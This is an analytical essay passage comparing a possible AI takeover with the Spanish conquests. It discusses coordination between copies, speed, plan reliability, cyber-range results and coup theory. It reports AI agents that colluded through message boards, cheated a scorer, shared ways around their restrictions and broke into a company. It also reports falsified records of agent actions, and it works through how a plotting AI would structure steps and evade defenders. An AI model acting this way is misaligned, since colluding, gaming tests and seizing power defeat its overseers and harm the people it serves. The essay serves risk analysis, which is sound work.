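Financiarul also reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors analyzed the scoring. An agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. In the earlier comparison between stealing and staying honest, this sets both the penalty for failure and the value of honesty to zero. Any chance of success then makes cheating worthwhile, unless the agent dislikes cheating at least as much as it values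 the result. Many agents in the same position could therefore reach the same decision without any prior agreement.

Training might explain why agents helped each other when they had nothing to gain, which fear of a bad mark does not explain. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July. The new agents started on the evening of 7 July without those messages, and some were communicating through the store within about 20 hours. OpenAI researchers said that the models had tended to set up such boards since at least May.

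A separate discovery in September suggests that the habit extended beyond one test. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a small, volunteer-run German wiki. Their tasks required looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts think these agents were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

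Agents running on the same model may solve a problem in quite different ways and still all tend to look for one another and share what they find. Tests of accuracy would not detect this consistency between runs. Erasing the agents' messages destroys a particular plan but leaves the tendency in the model, so instances that know nothing of earlier attempts to seize power could repeatedly start new ones.

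### What one test can show

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. They could not question the main model. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so instances of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. These instances made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5 per cent of the attackers had been instances of Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious trials.

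The 90 per cent that joined the attack were not a random sample of their model's instances either. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, and most never reached the board. Those that did usually had impossible tasks and had already begun looking for a way to cheat. An instance more inclined to report wrongdoing might have stopped before it got that far. A real plot could benefit from the same selection if its members had to seek it out, but not if it needed particular instances, such as those guarding a certain computer.

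Even with these limits, the incident is evidence that current agents can work together for days on something nobody asked them to do, but it is not evidence that they shared a long-term aim. They wanted to pass a test and were willing to help others pass it. At this scale, that was enough for them to break into a company, which weakens the view that copies would need to agree on a distant goal before they could do serious harm.

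The operation was still much easier than taking a state. The agents had to persist only for days, and a failed experiment usually lost them one run out of hundreds. They also didn't need to coordinate in secret. They complained among themselves about duplicated work, and under secrecy every redundant message would have added to the risk of exposure. They never achieved their overall aim, so it is hard to say how much of their organisation helped and how much distracted them.

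### Spoils that can be shared

The agents quarrelled less seriously than the conquistadors did. They argued about timing, overwritten files and mistaken identity, whereas Cortés and Narváez fought over who should command. Narváez's men followed Cortés only after losing a battle and hearing promises of riches. Hundreds of agents changed course, without payment, within hours of reading that someone had found a way into Hugging Face.

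This may be partly because the agents are more alike than the captains were, but what the agents wanted was also easier to share. A method of deceiving the scorer would have worked for all of them at once, and one agent passing would not have stopped another from passing. The gold of Peru and the government of Cuzco could not be shared this way, and the followers of Pizarro and Almagro killed one another over them. The incident does not show how copies would behave if only one of them could have what it wanted.

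A successful seizure of power would give the copies things to fight over. Instances might compete for computing power, or an older model might have to decide whether to let a newer one replace it. If all the copies wanted the same outcome, they would have little reason to fight, provided they agreed on how to bring it about. But if each copy wanted something for itself, they could cooperate until they won and then fight each other, as the Spaniards did in Peru. Identical training would not prevent this, since it would have given them all the same reason to fight.

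Factions formed by different companies' models would face that problem before they won as well as after. If each of five factions had a 0.5 per cent chance of betraying the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2.5 per cent. But people could offer a faction safety or resources in return for exposing the plot. If that raised each faction's chance of changing sides to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one betrayal would rise to about 67 per cent, even with so few conspirators.

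## Speed

The sooner a plot finishes, the less time its members have to betray it. Many writers expect an AI takeover to be much faster than any human conquest, but "speed" can mean three things. An AI system might think faster than a person, so that less time passes between decisions. Many copies of it might work on separate problems in parallel. Or it might take less calendar time to seize power.

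Faster thinking and more parallel work do not guarantee an earlier finish, because some steps must wait for others. Hunger could not weaken Tenochtitlan until Cortés closed the lake around it, and he needed warships to do that. A hundred more captains could have scouted a hundred roads at once, but they could not have starved the city before the ships were ready.

The time saved by thinking faster depends on how much of the plan consists of thinking. Suppose that half of a two-year campaign is spent thinking, and half marching, building and waiting. An agent that thinks 50 times faster than a person would cut the first half to about a week, but the campaign would still take just over a year. If marching, building and waiting made up only a tenth of the original two years, the campaign would take just under three months.

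### Conquest and consolidation

Cortés took two years and four months from his landing to the fall of Tenochtitlan. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an afternoon and was in Cuzco a year later. But Manco Inca's independent state at Vilcabamba held out until 1572, four decades after Atahualpa's capture and three after Pizarro's death. According to a review in the Native American news outlet ICT, Restall argues that the Spaniards took decades to control even the core areas of Mexico and Peru.

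The famous two years therefore cover the execution stage of one campaign. Keeping power took much longer, and no single conqueror had to stay for all of it, because the Spanish crown kept sending new officials. An AI system that seized power in two weeks might still need decades to secure it.

### How far ahead an agent must care

Speed does most to reduce the need for coherence at the attempt stage. One of Carlsmith's conditions for a rational attempt, set out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, is that the AI system cares about results far enough into the future. Its concern must last at least as long as

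time to seize power + time to use it.

Someone who has to fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan to rule the world that takes longer than that.

Suppose an AI system would need a year to do what it wants with its power. If seizing power takes two years, the system must care about what happens three years from now. If seizing power takes 15 days, it only needs to care about what happens a little over a year from now. A system that only wanted to change its own test score might use its power within seconds, so it would only need to care about what happens 15 days from now.

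Carlsmith expects that many takeover plans would still take "a decent amount of patience", and he considers this a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk. Those arguments often assume that an AI system will care about the whole future. The usual reason for expecting long-term aims is that companies will train systems on long tasks, but few tasks are that long. In his later essay, he sees no strong commercial case for systems with unlimited foresight. Many useful tasks are short, though some, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow over five years, require a system to look years ahead. A system could also come to care about the distant future by accident, for instance if it took "harmlessness" to include preventing harm that far ahead.

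A faster route to power would give more AI systems a motive to seize it. A system that cared only about finishing a week-long coding project would have no reason to begin a takeover that took two years, but it might have a reason to begin one that took two days.

Speed also reduces what an agent gives up by trying to take power. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to spend the next week with their family and also wants to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let this person check and recheck the paperclip, but it would mean a month away from home, so they would much rather stay with their family. If the takeover took an afternoon, the choice would be much closer.

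A fast seizure of power requires much less long-horizon persistence, measured in calendar time. An agent that expects its goals to change next month could still reasonably start a two-week plan. A short seizure also leaves less time for outside interference. If a company replaced its main model every six months, a two-year plot would have to survive about four replacements, while a 15-day plot would usually face none.

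### The number of dependent steps

Faster thinking does not remove steps from a plan. At 50 times human speed, two years of thinking takes about 15 days, but the agent still has to make the same decisions, and each may depend on the ones before it. If a plan has *n* steps that each succeed independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the plan, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ.

If an agent's plan has 100 steps, and each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of completing the plan without a failure. At 95 per cent per step, the chance is about 0.6 per cent, however quickly the agent works.

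*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate *s*. The number of steps is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has an even chance of completing a plan of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, the plan can be about 693 steps, or ten times as long. Small improvements in reliability could therefore matter more to an AI seeking power than large improvements in speed.

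Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* itself finds that models vary in accuracy during a task and sometimes correct their mistakes. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length and reported that success fell faster than the formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76 per cent of short tasks but only 22 per cent of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33 per cent. But the average for all ten models fell only from 76 to about 50 per cent, while the formula, applied to the short-task average, predicts a fall to 34 per cent. This comparison is rough because an average hides differences between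 models, but it does not suggest that the formula is generally too optimistic.

*Beyond pass@1* attributes the steeper declines to errors clustering, since an agent that forms a wrong idea usually sticks to it. For the same average reliability per step, clustering leaves more runs with no errors, so an agent might get through 100 steps more often than 0.6 per cent of the time, but it also makes the bad runs harder to rescue. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model" and similarly concludes that runs tend either to go fine or to derail catastrophically.

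### Steps that can be tried again

An agent is much more likely to complete a long task if it can retry a failed step. If each try succeeds 95 per cent of the time, two independent tries both fail only once in 400 times. The table gives the chance of completing 100 steps.

| Reliability per step | No retries | One harmless retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 99% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 78% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 37% |

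In much software work, an agent can plausibly retry without doing harm. If it is writing a program on its own machine, it can run the program, see it crash, and try again after losing only a few minutes. Thinking faster allows more tries per day. An agent at 50 times human speed could also spend ten times as much thought on every step, to check its work, and still finish in about five months what would take a human two years of thinking. The extra checking can make its work more reliable, provided that more thought finds the mistakes.

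Retrying failed steps might not help an AI agent much, because it may repeat the same mistakes. *LEAD* (2026), which studied long chains of simple reasoning steps, found that a model that was consistently wrong on even one step almost never completed the chain, although it handled the rest well. Majority voting did not help. Suppose that an agent fails 5 per cent of steps, and that half of those failures come from steps it would get wrong every time. With one retry per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 7 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if all its failures were independent.

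The agent must also notice that a step has failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error that led to failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the end, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, and no response fully removed the error. Often an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it.

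Wang and colleagues describe a separate case in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Thinking 50 times faster would only have made it finish those turns sooner, without helping it find the code.

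Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their study doesn't show how often agents recover. An AI model annotated the runs without a human check, and the runs come from collections published in 2025, so newer agents may do better. The study does show why going back to an earlier point is often not enough. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it.

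Retrying a step becomes dangerous when the step affects the outside world. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary programs can safely repeat a request by attaching a label that lets the receiver ignore duplicates. An AI agent rewrites its request each time, so the second version may differ and its label may not match the first. An agent restored to an earlier state can also forget that it has already acted and, for example, send a payment twice.

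In open conflict, a failed attempt usually changes the conditions for the next one. Cortés needed most of a year to prepare his second attempt on Tenochtitlan. An AI system whose first attack on a government's troops failed would then face an alert enemy.

A plotter would therefore do best to make as many steps as possible safe to retry, leaving few that must succeed the first time. If 90 of the 100 steps allowed one harmless retry and ten allowed none, an agent that succeeded on 95 per cent of attempts would complete the whole plan about 48 per cent of the time. Most of the risk would come from the ten steps that allowed no retry.

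### Factories, experiments and human decisions

How much calendar time AI systems would need to seize power depends on what they would have to build. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses American data on what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it put its output into making more machines. He assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and control robots, but no new technology and no superintelligence. He estimates that this economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

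Starting from today's economy would be slower, because suitable robots and the machines to build them are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This is very fast for an economy, but slow compared with 15 days. If an AI system had to wait for robots to replace people before it could seize power, it would need to persist longer than Cortés did.

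Binder argues that the usual bottlenecks would not stop this growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, for example, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He considers a few years of delay in adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. Ignoring such a delay is reasonable when forecasting economic growth, but the delay matters to an AI plotting to take power, because it would have to stay hidden in the meantime.

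Other writers think that superintelligent systems could avoid this wait by inventing better technology. Readers of the essay *The industrial explosion* objected that its estimates were too slow for a superintelligence. One proposal was to breed huge numbers of small organisms that reproduce as quickly as fruit flies, merge them into large biological robots, and have those build the factories. Cotra has predicted that a large population of superhuman AI agents will probably take a year or two to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule.

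Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) replies that almost nobody has worked out how long any particular technology of this kind would take. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds it plausible that AI systems could improve very quickly once they automated AI research, but is less sure that such inventions need only more and better workers. It says that fruit flies prove physical things can double within days, but are weak evidence that AI-built industry could do so. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and their equipment, and estimating the time from there. The only public example it could think of was Binder's design for a simple solar power system that abundant robots could double in weeks.

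Binder's estimate has better support than the predictions of nanotechnology because it rests on measured production. But it may overstate how long a seizure would take, because an AI might not need to build its own industrial base. It could instead take over existing machines by hacking or deceit. That would avoid most of the construction time, but the AI would still have to wait for people and physical processes. Equipment takes weeks to cross an ocean by ship, a cell culture takes days to grow, and a general might want a night to decide whether to change sides.

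Such delays can increase the persistence that a fast-thinking agent needs. If it ran continuously at 50 times human speed, it would do nearly 17 days' worth of thinking while the general slept for eight hours, and more than ten years' worth during a siege as long as Tenochtitlan's. The more it thought, the more chances it would have to drift from the plan. The agent could avoid most of this by pausing until something happened, but it would then be slower to notice if the general had changed his mind.

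## The gap in weapons and technology

A large lead in weapons can shorten a campaign more than fast thinking can, because a much better-armed attacker needs to fight fewer battles and find fewer allies. Historians disagree about how large the conquistadors' lead was.

### Steel, horses and ships

Cortés set out with few firearms. By HistoryNet's count, only 13 of his soldiers had harquebuses, which were early, unwieldy guns, and 32 had crossbows. He also had ten heavy cannons and four light ones. Most of his men fought with swords.

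Restall thinks the sword mattered most. He writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (excerpted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, 2012) that cannon were hard to move without roads and that gunpowder often became too damp to fire. A man with a harquebus was lucky to get off one shot before he had to use the gun as a club. A steel sword was longer than the local weapons and didn't break the way obsidian did. Its owner could fight for hours, kill many people and come away with light wounds.

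Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, gives technology a larger role, counting ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. She argues that metal armour made the Spaniards almost impervious to arrows, and that three horses could turn a dire situation into a rout of the enemy. After the disastrous retreat from Tenochtitlan in June 1520, Cortés fought a new campaign for several weeks before one of his men died. The advantage was smaller in narrow places. Hundreds of Spaniards died on the causeways during the retreat, and at least twice an ambush in a gorge killed more than forty.

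Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' lead was modest. In his talk, he pointed out that many of them gave up their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. But this is evidence only about protection against Aztec weapons. Spanish swords and pikes easily pierced cotton, according to HistoryNet, so a Spaniard who changed his armour still had the better weapon.

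Albuquerque is better evidence that a modest technological lead can be enough for conquest, because his enemies sometimes had more cannon and gunpowder than he did. Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armour and cannon were better made, but not dramatically so, and notes that Albuquerque fought many of his battles on land, where good ships were not enough. But Albuquerque wanted only ports, which a fleet could keep supplied.

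### Five hundred against fifty thousand

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better the soldiers of a small army must be to fight a large one to a draw. In his model, *n* soldiers, each *e* times as effective as an enemy soldier, face *N* enemies.

- Square law: if everyone can shoot at everyone on the other side, the small army needs *e* = (*N*/*n*)². Numbers count twice, because the larger army does more damage and can also absorb more.
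- Linear law: if the fighting is hand to hand, and only as many enemies can fight at once as the small army has men, it needs *e* = *N*/*n*.

For 500 men to match 50,000 whom they face at once, each must be 10,000 times as effective as an enemy under the square law, or 100 times under the linear law. Sword fighting is closer to the linear law, but a hundredfold advantage is still far more than historians claim for the Spaniards. Townsend herself accepts that without native allies, the Spaniards would eventually have been crushed by greater numbers or died of hunger. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, likewise says that Spanish weapons only partly made up for Mexican numbers.

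Both laws are crude because they assume that armies fight until one is destroyed. Real armies flee, surrender or stand aside, as Atahualpa's did after Pizarro seized him at Cajamarca. But the laws still show why it helps to fight enemies one after another. If the 50,000 come in 100 groups of 500, then under the square law the small army needs to be only 100 times as effective, because 100 × 500² is a hundredth of 50,000².

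The conquerors made up the rest by gaining strength as they went. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant said that, judging by their equipment, the conquistadors could have been expected to beat a force ten times their size, yet they defeated empires about 10,000 times as large. Another replied that a fixed multiplier was the wrong model. If each conquest helps with the next, a lead just large enough to start the process may be enough to finish it, and the size of the final conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer.

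Suppose each victory brings in enough allies to double a coalition's strength. The table shows how many victories 500 men need before they can meet 50,000 on equal terms under the linear law, and their chance of winning them all if they have a 90 per cent chance in each battle.

| Enemy soldiers each man is worth | Victories needed first | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 48% |
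| 10 | 4 | 66% |
| 30 | 2 | 81% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The wider the gap in weapons, the fewer steps a leader has to plan and carry out, and the less long-term persistence the execution stage requires. A wide gap also makes an attempt more attractive because it raises the chance of success.

Cortés planned part of the sequence himself. He burned more than ten Tlaxcalan settlements until Tlaxcala made peace, and then marched on with its warriors. But part of the sequence resulted from existing divisions among his opponents, since Tlaxcala was already hostile to Tenochtitlan.

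Townsend also argues that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have conquered the Aztecs, because the technology gap would have remained. Restall stresses how close each conquest came to failing, and says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Both can be right, because when a gap lasts for decades, one expedition can succeed after many others have failed, even if no single captain keeps trying. Similarly, an AI system could seize power after several others had tried and failed, if people had not closed the gap in the meantime.

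### Smallpox

The readers who objected to Kokotajlo's essay thought that disease was the main reason the conquistadors succeeded. The epidemic that reached Peru before Pizarro probably killed the emperor and his heir, which started the civil war that Atahualpa had just won. One reader added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Incas. Africans had long been exposed to the diseases that killed so many people in the Americas.

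Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He also argued that even if an epidemic had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. The reader answered that a state that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than that. This exchange led Kokotajlo to add the caveat about chaos and disruption that he later withdrew after reading three histories.

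One of his reasons was that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, but Townsend doubts this. The Spanish king could lawfully annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war, so Cortés had a motive to report that Moctezuma had submitted early. Townsend thinks Cortés more likely spent the winter as an honoured guest and put Moctezuma in irons only in April 1520, when Narváez landed. If so, the Spaniards' record before the epidemic is much less impressive: a few months as guests, a short period of control and a rout.

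Historians don't agree about the epidemic either. Macmillan's textbook calls European viruses "even more powerful weapons" than steel and gunpowder. Restall names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the main causes, and thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. Townsend remarks that disease arguably didn't decide the war, because it weakened the Spaniards' allies as well as the Aztecs. That is a good reason to doubt that smallpox changed the balance of numbers much in Mexico, but its timing could still have mattered. It struck Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, while the Spaniards were recovering from their defeat, and killed Moctezuma's successor.

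Kokotajlo may be right that a small force could have won without the epidemic, but the inference about coherence is more doubtful. Nobody planned the smallpox, and it weakened the Spaniards' enemies however badly the Spaniards behaved. To the extent that smallpox decided the outcome, the conquest shows that an incoherent attacker can win with the help of luck.

An AI system could have similar luck. A pandemic, a war between states or a financial crash might disable a government that the system could not have defeated on its own. But the shock would have to spare the attacker. Most of the Spaniards were probably immune to smallpox because they had had it as children. A disease would not infect an AI system, but it could kill the technicians who kept the system running, and a war could cut off its electricity. The system would also have to be ready to act when the shock came, which might take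 years of waiting or more luck.

### Weapons that belong to someone else

Conquistadors owned their weapons, but an AI system starts with none, so people would have to give it some or it would have to take control of machines that others had built. Kokotajlo doesn't think the machines would need to be exotic. In the talk, he suggested that the modern equivalent of steel armour might be a rifle with a camera that fires only when the bullet will hit. Somebody would still have to carry that rifle. In his essay, he listed advantages that need no new hardware, including better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences, hacking and propaganda.

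When an attacker takes control of one of its opponent's machines, the difference in numbers shifts by two, because the attacker gains a machine and the opponent loses one. Suppose a state has 100 armed drones and an AI system has none. If the system takes control of 30, it faces the other 70, and under Lanchester's square law each of its drones must be about 5.4 times as effective as each of the state's to fight to a draw. If it takes control of 50, the sides are even.

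All 100 drones might also run the same software and have the same flaw, so one attack could capture them all. The attacker would then need much less planning than Cortés, who had to win his allies city by city. But if the state found the flaw first, it could repair every drone with a single update. People would also still have to refuel and rearm any captured drones.

An AI system might widen its lead during the contest by doing its own research. Cortés did this on a small scale when he built warships for the lake, but his swords did not improve during the war. A system that was improving faster than its opponents would have a reason to delay its attempt, but it would have to keep the same aim until the fighting started, just as if it were waiting for robots. It would need less persistence if it already had the lead.

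### Tests on simulated networks

Hacking is where researchers have best measured what an AI system could do with other people's machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model completed this range, in April 2026, when Anthropic's model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten and had also completed an industrial range that the earlier version could not.

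If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the model could have doubled its success rate by raising its reliability per step from about 96.3 to about 98.4 per cent.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

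The models received one objective, to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator account, and had to work out how to do it themselves. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

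This is good evidence that current models can repeatedly keep to an assigned aim through many hours of difficult, untidy work. It is weaker evidence of consistency between runs than a perfect score suggests, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries. The models' instructions also supplied the aim, as in nearly all tests of persistence.

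The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a small lead between models can become a large one against a particular target. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while the next generation always did. The difference was less extreme when the security company Irregular tested the models on real, current software with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of easy tasks, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30 per cent of medium ones, up from 15 per cent.

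Zero Energy was easier than a well-defended network in several ways. Help Net Security lists most of them:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside.
- AISI had turned off some of the security features of Windows, because they did not work well in the simulation.
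- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

The results are much weaker evidence about military power. An intruder with an administrator's password can read files, delete them and lock out the staff, but it cannot physically hold territory. Armed forces can keep important systems off the internet, and a crew can sometimes disconnect a machine or operate it by hand. The tests also end when the model reaches its objective. A seizure of power would require the intruder to keep its access after the owners had noticed it and begun to remove it, which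 none of these tests measured.

### Defenders with AI of their own

The Aztecs could not make steel or breed horses in time to save Tenochtitlan. People defending themselves against an AI system could use similar AI systems, and some already do. Over two weeks in 2026, AISI used frontier models to look for errors in a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, and more defenders later.

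Defenders can gain time when the best models are not freely available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to the closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

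The interval before human criminals can download a new model helps defenders. It may not help them against a rogue AI system, which could itself be a company's newest model and more capable than anything the defenders had. The defenders would then have to rely on older models or on other copies of the rogue system, which might not report what they found. But the defenders would still control the machines, and could test their own systems for months in advance or disconnect them.

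An attacker would need more coherence against capable defenders. They would narrow the gap, so the attacker would have to take more steps, and each mistake would do more damage to its chances. On The Last Ones, a model is not penalised for an action that would set off an alarm, so it can often fail and try again. With one harmless retry per step, an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time at each of 32 independent steps would complete the attack about 92 per cent of the time. If defenders caught it at the first mistake, it would succeed only about 19 per cent of the time.

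## Acceptance as a ruler, and power that is handed over

An attacker who controls a country's computers and drones still cannot govern it unless enough people follow orders. Conquerors had the same problem after a battle, and they worked hard to gain legitimacy. A ruler has legitimacy when people believe the ruler is entitled to obedience, or expect that others believe it.

### Borrowed titles

Cortés first needed legitimacy among his own men. His commission from Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, let him explore and trade, but not conquer or settle. Within three months of landing, his supporters founded a town on the Gulf coast, Villa Rica de la Vera Cruz, and formed a council to run it. Cortés resigned his commission to the council, which then appointed him chief justice and captain-general in the king's name. A Castilian town could appeal directly to the crown, so on paper he now answered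 to the king instead of Velázquez.

The councillors were Cortés's friends and owed him their posts, so the arrangement probably fooled few people. But it gave nervous soldiers an answer to the charge of rebellion, and it gave the king a respectable reason to approve the conquest if it proved profitable. Cortés helped his case by telling the king much the same story in each letter. Charles V named him governor of New Spain in October 1522, a year after Tenochtitlan fell.

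The conquerors governed native subjects through native rulers. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader noted that Cortés, Díaz and the Florentine Codex (a history that native scholars compiled with a Spanish friar) all report the Aztecs saying they had long awaited the return of their rightful rulers. The reader added that nobody can tell whether the Aztecs meant it literally. The story suited Cortés, who had a legal motive to report that they had submitted willingly.

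Pizarro's captive, Atahualpa, was more useful. He gave orders from his prison for eight months. His subjects collected the ransom, his men killed the brother he had defeated, and his generals held back their armies. After executing him, the Spaniards needed a replacement. Their first choice died within months, so they crowned Manco Inca in Cuzco. Pizarro's brothers then imprisoned Manco and demanded more gold, and one of them took his wife. Manco rebelled in 1536, and the Spaniards nearly lost the city. They soon crowned another member of his family.

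Another reader of the talk, following the geographer Jared Diamond, suggested that the Incas could not have imagined someone inviting an emperor to parley and then kidnapping him. A third replied that the Incas understood deception well, and that European kings had walked into ambushes too. Kokotajlo again pointed to the Spaniards' experience of meeting unfamiliar peoples. Whatever made the ambush work, it took only one afternoon of coordinated action, while ruling through Manco required years of decent treatment, which the Spaniards did not manage.

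### Coups and the side that will win

People probably obeyed a captive emperor partly because each expected the others to keep obeying him. The political scientist Naunihal Singh gives a similar explanation of military coups in *Seizing Power*. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, rather than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. In such a game, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. An officer who backs the losing side may face a firing squad, so he tries to work out which side his fellow officers will join.

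A simple model shows why his own opinions might matter so little. Let *q* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed, *a* his reward for backing the winner, *b* his punishment for backing the loser, and *c* the value he puts on staying loyal to the government whatever happens. He joins the coup if

*q* > ½ + *c* / 2(*a* + *b*).

Suppose that *a*, the reward for backing the winning side, is 10 and *b*, the penalty for backing the losing side, is 90. An officer who doesn't care who governs joins if he thinks the coup has a better than even chance. One who values loyalty at 10, as much as the reward, joins if he puts the chance above 55 per cent. The plotters can therefore gain more by changing officers' expectations about whether the coup will succeed than by changing their preferences about who governs.

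Singh's interviews in Ghana support this. The historian Danny Orbach (2017) writes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh spoke to said their politics had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that this would explain why coups are rarely bloody, since officers will not sacrifice their men to a lost cause.

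The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is Singh's hardest case, because all the senior officers supported it. Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment. Popularity does not seem to protect a government from a coup. In Chile, Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36 per cent in 1970 to 44 per cent in March 1973, and the armed forces overthrew him six months later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the Chilean coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover.

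Rank also affects a coup's chances. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compiled their own list of 477 attempts and found that senior officers within the political elite succeed much more often than officers outside it. Singh's explanation is that generals are better placed to convince everyone that the outcome is settled. But Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, cautions against reading too much into success rates. His model assumes that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore reflects the odds plotters are willing to accept, and generals might succeed more often simply because they insist on better ones.

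Orbach broadly accepts the theory but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data begin only in 1950. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Once it was clear he had survived, nobody believed them, because both sides assumed ordinary soldiers would not act against him while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers seemed to be winning over the undecided until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Most officers regarded the emperor as divine, and after his order even the rebels' sympathisers abandoned them.

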